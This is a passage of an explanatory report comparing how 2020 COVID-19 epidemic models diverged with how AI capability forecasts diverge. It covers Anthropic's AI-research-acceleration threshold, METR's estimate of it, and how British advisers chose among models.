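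The deaths therefore could not show which version was right. The team centred the vulnerable share on 1% or 0.1% before fitting the model, and the fit gave them no reason to change it. They also ran the model with shares of 3% and 10%, equivalent to fatality rates of 0.42% and 1.4%, and estimated that far fewer people had already been infected. Imperial's fatality rate of 0.9% lies between those two, so the Oxford model could have produced an epidemic close to Imperial's if the team had used that rate.

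#### What 300 deaths can mean

Suppose that a country of 67 million people has recorded 300 deaths, that deaths follow infections by three weeks, and that infections double every five days until the virus begins to run out of people. Dividing 300 by the fatality rate gives the number of people infected three weeks ago. A three-group model with a reproduction number of 2.4 then gives roughly the following:

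| | Fatality rate 0.9% | Fatality rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Infected by three weeks ago | 33,000 | 3 million |
| Infected by today | 600,000 (1% of the population) | 27 million (40%) |
| Time until infections peak | More than a month | About a week |
| Total deaths if nobody acts | 530,000 | 5,900 |

Under one model, a lockdown could save hundreds of thousands of lives, while under the other it would come too late to prevent many deaths. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) found in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* that adding intensive care data did not remove the ambiguity. They varied four uncertain assumptions in a simulation, and several combinations produced realistic numbers of both deaths and intensive care admissions but widely different numbers of infected and immune people.

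#### How antibody surveys settled it

The official death count ruled out the most extreme Oxford scenario before mid-April. At a fatality rate of 0.014%, the virus would kill about 9,400 people if it infected everyone in the United Kingdom, and the count had already passed that figure. But a rate of 0.14% would allow up to 94,000 deaths, so the count could not yet rule out the scenarios in which more than a third of the country had caught the virus.

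Antibody surveys could help test the models' fatality rates by finding past infections that nobody had diagnosed, since most people carry antibodies after an infection. Lourenço and colleagues had called urgently for such surveys. Spain's national survey in the spring of 2020 found antibodies in about 5% of people, and a large English survey that summer found them in about 6%. If 6% of the British population, or about 4 million people, had caught the virus, the roughly 40,000 recorded deaths implied a fatality rate of about 1%. That was close to Imperial's estimate of 0.9% and far above Oxford's lower figures.

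Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* estimated that 3.2% to 4% of people across 11 European countries had been infected by early May. The estimate agrees with the surveys but adds little to them, because it comes from a model that infers infections from deaths.

Antibody surveys came too late to inform the first lockdowns. When governments had to decide in mid-March, they had no reliable test they could use on a large sample.

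### Five sources of divergence

The 2020 models disagreed for five reasons: different questions, different assumed policies, different inputs, different structures and poor data. Most of the large gaps between forecasts had more than one of these causes.

| Gap | Main source |
|---|---|
| 2.2 million US deaths (Imperial) and 81,114 (IHME) | Different questions and assumed policies |
| 510,000 British deaths and 8,700, both from Imperial | Different assumed policies |
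| Few Britons infected by mid-March (Imperial) and 36–68% (Oxford) | Different fatality rates, which the data were too poor to settle |
| 72,433 US deaths and 134,475, both from IHME within days | Different structure, and partly different assumed policies |
| 66,314 UK deaths and 37,000, both from IHME within days | Poor data |

#### Questions and policies

The Imperial team wanted to compare policies, including doing nothing, while the IHME team wanted to tell hospitals what to prepare for. The Oxford team was trying to reconstruct the epidemic's past course and gave no death toll for the months ahead. Its results were relevant to the future only for what they implied about how many people could still be infected.

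The American totals differ 27-fold because they rest on different assumptions about the response to the virus, not about the virus itself. Imperial projected 2.2 million deaths if nobody did anything, while IHME projected 81,114 on the assumption that every state would soon impose strict distancing and keep it. The British figures allow a fairer comparison. Across all its suppression scenarios, Imperial projected between 5,600 and 120,000 British deaths over two years, most of which falls within IHME's range of 14,573 to 219,211 for the first wave. The Conversation noted at the time that the two models gave roughly the same range for Britain.

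The philosopher Andrew Schroeder goes further in defending IHME, arguing in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) that the April model is best read as a conditional projection. Its title on IHME's website included the words "assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and much of the United States never had such distancing. On this reading, the gap between the projection of about 60,000 deaths and the 107,000 Americans who had died by the end of May suggests that weak measures caused some 47,000 deaths, and doesn't refute the projection. Schroeder thinks 60,000 was a plausible figure for a strict lockdown, since Germany, with a quarter of the US population, had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave.

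Schroeder acknowledges that IHME's own staff did not treat the model this way. The institute's director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying his team had been "willing to make a forecast".

Places where the condition held also provide a test of the defence. Italy was under a strict national lockdown from 9 March until early May. In early April IHME projected 20,300 Italian deaths, with an upper limit of 22,824. By 4 May it was projecting 31,458, with a lower limit of 29,605. For New York State, which also had a stay-at-home order throughout, IHME's upper limit at the end of March was 22,255, and its lower limit was later 29,248. Changes in how officials counted deaths may explain part of the New York gap. Even so, IHME's projections were too low in places that did roughly what the model assumed, so unrealistic assumptions about policy cannot be the whole explanation.

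#### Inputs

Imperial changed its own advice after one input changed. British planners had been using estimates of intensive care demand that were half what the experience of Italy and Britain suggested. Once the team had the higher figure, mitigation no longer looked possible without overwhelming hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days.

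The effect of an uncertain input depends on the scenario. In Imperial's model, raising the reproduction number from 2.0 to 2.6 increased projected deaths by about a third if no action was taken, from 410,000 to 550,000. Under the strictest suppression policy, the same change more than doubled projected deaths, from 5,600 to 12,000.

Researchers in VECMA, a European programme on uncertainty in computer models, later tested Imperial's code systematically. *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, from CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, summarises the work. The code has 940 inputs, too many to vary together. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers varied 60 in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that had a noticeable effect. They gave each a range of plausible values, all equally likely, and ran the code about 3,000 times for each of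 two suppression scenarios. An algorithm concentrated the runs on the inputs that most affected the predicted death toll.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before a sick person self-isolates, and how well social distancing works. Only the first is a property of the virus, while the other two depend on how people behave under rules that nobody in Britain had yet lived under in March 2020.

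The researchers also measured how much the code amplified uncertainty in its inputs. To compare inputs with outputs, they divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean. The inputs varied by about 20% on average. Projected deaths varied by 61% in the stricter scenario, about three times as much, and by 39% in the looser one. In the stricter scenario, the average death toll was nearly double the code's standard result, with a small chance of a toll five or six times higher.

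Compounding probably explains much of the disagreement. If each infected person infects 0.9 others, new infections fall by about two-thirds over ten rounds of transmission, or about two months. If each infects 1.1 others, new infections rise by a factor of 2.6 over the same period. A difference of about a fifth in contacts therefore produces a sevenfold difference in infections. Successful suppression keeps the reproduction number close to 1, so a small error in estimating it can determine whether a model forecasts a shrinking or a growing epidemic.

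Britain's actual death toll was higher than almost all of the simulated tolls in both scenarios. As CWI notes, the scenarios in Report 9 closest to real British policy gave about half the deaths that occurred. The simulated epidemics started too slowly, which suggests the virus was spreading in Britain earlier than the Imperial team assumed. The researchers held the reproduction number and the rules for starting and stopping distancing fixed within each scenario, so their ranges left out some of the largest uncertainties. A policymaker who saw the range from one scenario would have known more than one who saw a single number, but would still have been too confident.

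#### Structure

The antibody surveys could settle the dispute between Imperial and Oxford but could not have corrected IHME's early model, which did not use a fatality rate.

In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) criticised the IHME model in mid-April as a statistical model "with no epidemiologic basis". They doubted that distancing would work as well everywhere as in the few places that had already flattened their curves, since China had acted after only 17 deaths and South Korea had tested widely. They also warned that a bell curve cannot represent a second wave. Theo Vos of IHME told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that his team was becoming more confident that places outside the United States were a good guide to the shape of the curve.

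The Italian figures suggest that the main problem was the curve's symmetrical shape. More data from Italy had narrowed IHME's range, but the range was still wrong. Before a lockdown, with a reproduction number of 2.4 and about 6.5 days between one infection and the next, infections double in about five days. If a lockdown lowers the reproduction number to 0.8, infections take about 20 days to halve. Deaths therefore rise much faster than they fall, and a symmetrical curve leaves out much of the decline.

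The American intervals were also too narrow. *Learning as We Go* (2020) compared the first IHME projections with actual deaths and found that on a given day between 51% and 76% of states had death counts outside the 95% interval. A well-calibrated interval would miss about 5%. The study also found that IHME's updates did not make the central estimates more accurate. Schroeder's defence is little help here, because the study appeared in April, within weeks of the first projections, and most of the deaths it counted came from infections that predated the assumed policies. Jewell and colleagues had warned that the intervals, though already wide, did not account for errors in the data or in the choice of model.

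On 4 May, IHME switched to a hybrid model that kept the fitted curve but added a model of transmission. The new model could account for people's movements, testing and the end of restrictions, and could project a resurgence. GeekWire pointed out that the bottom of the new range, 95,092 deaths, was well above the 72,433 that IHME had projected a few days before. More than 68,000 Americans had already died by then. Part of the increase came from IHME's new expectation that 31 states would ease distancing by 11 May, and part from the change in the model's structure. IHME did not separate the two effects in its announcement.

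#### Poor data

In early April, IHME's upper limit for deaths in Italy was only 1.2 times its lower limit, while for Britain it was 15 times. IHME used the same method for both countries, but Britain was earlier in its epidemic and had a much shorter record of deaths to fit. The Standard's *UK institute revises down deaths forecast to 36000* reported that four more days of British data lowered the central estimate from about 66,000 to 37,000. The new estimate was well inside the old range, so the range had worked in this case, but it was so wide that it could have supported almost any policy.

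The death counts were also unreliable. Jewell and colleagues noted that Italy reported only hospital deaths, and that unexplained extra deaths in Bergamo were several times the official COVID-19 toll. Undercounting by a constant share need not distort a fitted curve, but reporting delays make early growth look slower than it is, and IHME's method relied heavily on early growth.

IHME's estimate for Britain had fallen to 27,100 by the start of May, then rose by about half to 40,555 on 4 May. This increase happened without the switch to the hybrid model that had raised the American total, because IHME had not yet applied that model to Europe.

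## Why AI capability forecasts disagree

Imperial and Oxford disagreed about how many people had already caught the virus, and antibody surveys settled the question within months. AI forecasts are harder to reconcile, partly because many are about different events. In 2026, circulating forecasts for when AI would match or overtake people ranged from 2027 to 2116.

### The current dates

Some of the more distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute asked a panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that this would happen this century, and the experts' figure was similar. Assuming it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance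 by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

METR publishes a trend rather than a predicted date. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass a working month (about 170 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028.

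The AI Futures Project forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, its term for an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly more by the summer.

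Cotra (2026) gives the earliest date in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that if the recent acceleration in AI progress compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Experts on the panel | 2050 |
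| The same | Superforecasters on the panel | 2047 |
| A model completes half of the checkable tasks that take a person a working year | Trend from Kinniment and colleagues, extended | Autumn 2028 |
| The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| Superintelligence, if the current acceleration compounds | Cotra | By November 2027 |

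Several of these forecasts could be right at the same time. Models could complete year-long programming tasks in 2028 and still be worse than good lawyers and architects in 2045. Cotra's date also depends on the acceleration continuing, so she could accept the arithmetic and still expect something to interrupt it.

### How much definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues show how much a forecast date can depend on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to deployment, since an economy takes time to adopt a machine that could do a job. But the survey's instructions for both questions were to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Occupations are made up of tasks,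 so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. The median dates for these two nearly equivalent conditions are 69 years apart, which is a reason to distrust both dates.

Definitions on forecasting platforms have other faults. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises a definition used on Metaculus, a popular platform, as both too strict and too lax. It requires general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI, but it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or original scientific insight. A model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A statute that used the same definition would have the same faults.

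Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

METR's trend suggests an earlier date than any of them. For leading models in 2025, the task length at 80% success was between a fifth and a tenth of the length at 50%. If that still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% means about three to five hours at 80%, and the trend reaches eight hours at 80% in the first half of 2027. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR published its latest figures, so part of this gap may reflect older information.

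Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in expert forecasts was each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half was disagreement between experts. A regulator who relied on one expert would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert was candid about their own. According to Sarma and colleagues, even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

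### Does AI research speed itself up?

The main structural disagreement is over the strength of the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. Forecasters who think it is strong predict dates in the 2020s, while those who think it is weak project progress closer to the historical trend.

#### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even the current speedup is hard to measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI tools became common, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that, if each line of code were as good as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output under all the standard economic models he tried. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.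 When METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of the work.

These figures are answers to different questions. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a genuine fourfold speedup would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes such a speedup as very unlikely.

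Cotra reasons in the other direction, from the pace of AI progress to how much faster researchers must be working. She measures AI ability by *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose AI research assistants double the total growth rate without affecting how fast training compute grows. The algorithmic part of that rate then has to more than double. It must triple if the two parts were equal at the start, or rise to 2.5 times its original size if it was twice as large as the compute part.

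Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and reaches a speedup of very roughly ten. Anthropic staff put their own speedup at about twelve in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

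#### Experiments and computing power

The square root in Cotra's formula is an assumption, and forecasts are sensitive to it. Suppose AI makes researchers 100 times faster while their experimental compute stays the same. In the general version of the formula, labour has a weight *a* between 0 and 1, and the pace of research progress is multiplied by 100 to the power *a*.

| Weight on labour | Increase in the pace of algorithmic progress |
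|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 4 times |

The limit could be stricter than any of these. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, and AI speeds up only the other half, the project can at most double its speed. Someone who expects rapid acceleration can reply that faster researchers would also choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and waste less compute. That is plausible but untested, because no research organisation has run at 100 times its normal speed.

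Anthropic may hold the best evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so other forecasters cannot check it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

#### Whether the loop gains or loses speed

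If AI does all the research and compute never limits progress, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work. If it takes 1.8 times as much work, the doubled workforce needs only 90% as long as it took for the last doubling, and progress keeps speeding up. If it takes 2.2 times as much, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, and progress slows. Published estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find are too rough to distinguish between these cases.

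### How one curve moved the AI 2027 date

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its timelines model extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters by applying this one and two alternatives to the current figures, a horizon of 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

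| Horizon reached | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Ten working years | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| A thousand working years | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2031 | Late 2037 |

The curves are a year apart in the first row and more than eight years apart in the last. A year of data would barely distinguish them, because the highest and lowest curves would differ by slightly less than a factor of two, and METR's measurements can be wrong by that much. After two years, those two curves would differ by a factor of about 30.

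On the shortening curve, infinitely many doublings take only 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only one-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can manage 27-hour tasks. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous titotal (2025), objected that the forecasting model's starting data therefore hardly mattered, and that the shape of the curve had been given little theoretical or empirical support.

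There is reason to expect such a bend, because an AI able to do everything a person can do would have no finite time horizon on this measure, so a steady exponential must eventually be too slow. But a forecaster cannot work out from this argument whether the bend starts when the horizon reaches a day, a year or a century of work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer asks Lifland when time horizons "go infinite".

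The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model it replaced. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. About three months later, Kokotajlo moved his date roughly a year and a half earlier. If a law had been tied to the group's median, its expected start date would have moved by years within a few months.

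Other forecasters moved with them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individuals' published dates and shows that only one person moved their date earlier during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. A perfectly rational forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable. A run of revisions in one direction could mean that forecasters follow each other, or only that they read the same news.

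### From ability to real-world effect

METR's time horizons come from tasks that a computer can check, which are also the tasks AI companies can train models on most effectively. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR also tried models on less structured work. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who thinks skill at coding will soon carry over to judgement can use METR's trend to support an early date, while one who doubts this can accept all the same data and still forecast 2050.

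People would still have to put even an AI with good judgement to use, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this takes decades. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to rebuild their workshops around it. Critics usually reply that software reaches customers immediately and that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself.

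How much slow adoption matters for regulation depends on the danger. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would delay mass unemployment, but it would do little to delay a cyberattack or an acceleration of research inside a single company. A forecast of economic effects is therefore a poor trigger for rules about cyberattacks or accelerated research.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, but some shorter-range ones have. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other, as Hadshar describes in an account written with the institute. Several questions were about AI, and the institute later calculated the probability each group had given to AI systems doing at least as well as they actually did.

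| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

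Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters much more so. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached it in July 2025. The four errors are weaker evidence than they look because they share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models after 2022.

The 46 specialists surveyed for the institute's 2025 study of biological risk made a similar error. Their median forecast for when an AI model would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work was 2030 or later, but testing then showed that OpenAI's o3 model had probably reached that level in April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts. The specialists also put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI had such abilities.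 A rule that waited for their median date would have been at least five years late, whereas one that applied the 1.5% estimate as soon as a model passed the test would have come into force at once, although nobody can yet check whether that estimate was right.

Cotra's forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 is a more ambiguous example. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she gave a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been too cautious. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to her original median, but it comes from a different and harder set of tasks.

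Forecasters have also been too optimistic. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

Recent forecasts of AI test scores mostly predicted too little progress. That doesn't justify moving every AI forecast earlier by a fixed amount, because there is much less evidence about forecasts of AI's effects in the wider world, and that evidence overrepresents forecasts that were too late. If an expert predicts an event for 2040, the date is proved too late as soon as the event happens before then, but it can't be proved too early until 2040 has passed without the event.

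### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has made the research feedback loop itself a trigger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026 as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
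2. The increase is plausibly the result of AI automating that research, and not of faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The word "observes" makes this a measured trigger, and the word "expects" also makes it a forecast trigger.

#### What Anthropic reported in August

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa reports that a private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and suggested that "roughly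 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its review of the February edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was less critical of the August edition. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

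#### What METR estimated in November

On the same day, METR published its own investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on training compute and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

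Its main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny report these results:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
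| AECI, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Changing that assumption produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. IHME's intervals in 2020 also left out uncertainty about modelling assumptions.

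METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the sudden improvement that came with Claude Mythos Preview, had instead suggested that Anthropic might be optimising more heavily for its internal tests, or that an unusually large training run had produced a temporary jump. METR has since confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration.

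The estimated speedup depends a lot on models the public cannot use, and including them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. The result surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

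METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That danger is real, since publishing a method for accelerating AI research could cause the very acceleration the threshold is meant to flag. The redactions also mean that outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, just as the public would have to trust a probability from a sealed evaluator under Abaluck's scheme.

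#### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence, concludes that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

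More precise test scores would not settle this, because the baseline in Anthropic's policy is also open to argument. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average rate over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 10% higher than METR's average, an estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.7. But if AI was already helping noticeably during 2025, the right baseline is slower and the estimate rises, perhaps above two.

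The second condition raises a similar problem. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. A strict reader could say that AI has not yet doubled the pace. Cotra's summary requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI, and 80% is probably enough for that.

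Someone who doubts that the pace has doubled might still expect it to double. If the present figure is 1.9 and nothing obvious prevents further acceleration, the forecast half of the trigger looks easier to meet than the measured half. But Cotra's summary of the policy gives no probability or deadline. One person might say that Anthropic "expects" a doubling if it sees a 51% chance of one within a year, while another would require near-certainty within a month.

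Both halves of the trigger are therefore open to dispute this close to the threshold, even though METR had months of access to the company's data. An estimate of 1.1 or 4 would have left much less to dispute. At 1.9, someone has to choose the baseline, the set of models and the required degree of confidence, and Anthropic currently makes those choices when assessing itself.

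## How decision-makers chose and dismissed models

Nobody had agreed in advance which epidemic models would count, so governments in 2020 were as free to choose among them as Anthropic is to choose how it measures its own progress. *Selection* means adopting or rejecting a model because of its conclusion, author or timing rather than its tested accuracy. Some selection was unavoidable in March 2020, when no model of the new virus had a record to test. By October, ministers could have compared the models with months of recorded deaths.

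### Britain's first lockdown

The British government's advisers already had an estimate of deaths close to the headline figure in Report 9, which many accounts credit or blame for Britain's first lockdown. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises British ministers in a crisis, and in 2020 it had a subgroup of academic modellers called SPI-M-O. Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, traced their advice through minutes and official papers. By early March SAGE was working with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst outcome it thought realistic enough to plan for, in which 80% of the population caught the virus and about 520,000 people died, slightly more than in Report 9. A SAGE paper of 26 February also contained a warning that demand for beds would probably exceed supply well before the peak.

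SAGE did not yet have a policy that would prevent this. Its members assumed that the government could impose restrictions only once, for about 13 to 17 weeks, so strict suppression in the spring would only postpone the epidemic until the autumn, when hospitals are busier. On 5 March SAGE therefore supported only isolating patients and their households, followed about two weeks later by isolating vulnerable people. A paper of 9 March called it "ideal" to use only some of the available measures.

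In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues modelled a more drastic option, in which schools would close and people would keep their distance whenever cases rose sharply. These measures would be in force about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. Birch found no earlier official document that treated this option as realistic. He thinks it explains the change of strategy better than the bed shortage, which SAGE had expected for weeks. Ferguson and colleagues said they changed their own advice because the estimate of intensive care demand had doubled. Both explanations could be right, since the higher estimate ruled out the old plan and the repeated closures offered a new one.

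The recommendation also depended on a value judgement. Ferguson and colleagues called suppression "the only viable strategy", which assumes that overwhelmed hospitals are worse than long school closures, and an epidemic model cannot establish that. Birch thinks scientists should normally describe the options and leave the choice to politicians, because voters cannot remove scientists from office. He defends the March recommendation as an exception because, in that emergency, a neutral list of options might not have led to action in time.

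SAGE did not simply adopt Report 9. The government's web page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), lists it as one of four papers behind SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020). In that statement, dated 16 March, the modellers agreed that the existing plan was very unlikely to keep intensive care from being overwhelmed. They could not tell whether general social distancing would be enough without school closures, but they thought the two together were likely to control the epidemic, and they wanted the government to start as soon as practical. That day SAGE asked only for more social distancing, and it did not support closing schools until 18 March.

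The prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, later told Parliament that officials had informally discussed a plan of this type on the evening of 13 March. Other models and the news from Wuhan and Lombardy also suggested that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Report 9 probably brought the decision forward by some days and made it more definite, but the government had strong reasons to act without it.

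### How the modellers reached a consensus

SPI-M-O's consensus process limited the influence of any one model. In the first months, each group brought its own estimates, and the members discussed them until they agreed on a statement. From May 2020, SPI-M-O statistically combined estimates of the reproduction number, often from more than ten models, and gave each model equal weight. *Chapter 5* of an official UK government review of the pandemic recommends using at least three models. Ministers are less likely to be misled by a coding error or one group's bias if several models agree, and any disagreement prompts the modellers to look for the cause.

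The process was weakest in March, when ministers needed it most. Only large modelling groups could switch staff to COVID-19 quickly, so fewer people were available to check each result. Imperial also had a strong presence on the committee, according to Steven Riley's evidence in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023).

Consensus also takes time. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that his group published its first estimate of the infection fatality rate on 11 February, but SPI-M-O did not include one in a consensus statement until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups. He now thinks infections were doubling about every four days by mid-March. At that rate, they would multiply more than twentyfold during a 19-day delay. A rule that requires several forecasters to agree before a trigger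 takes effect would cause the same kind of delay.

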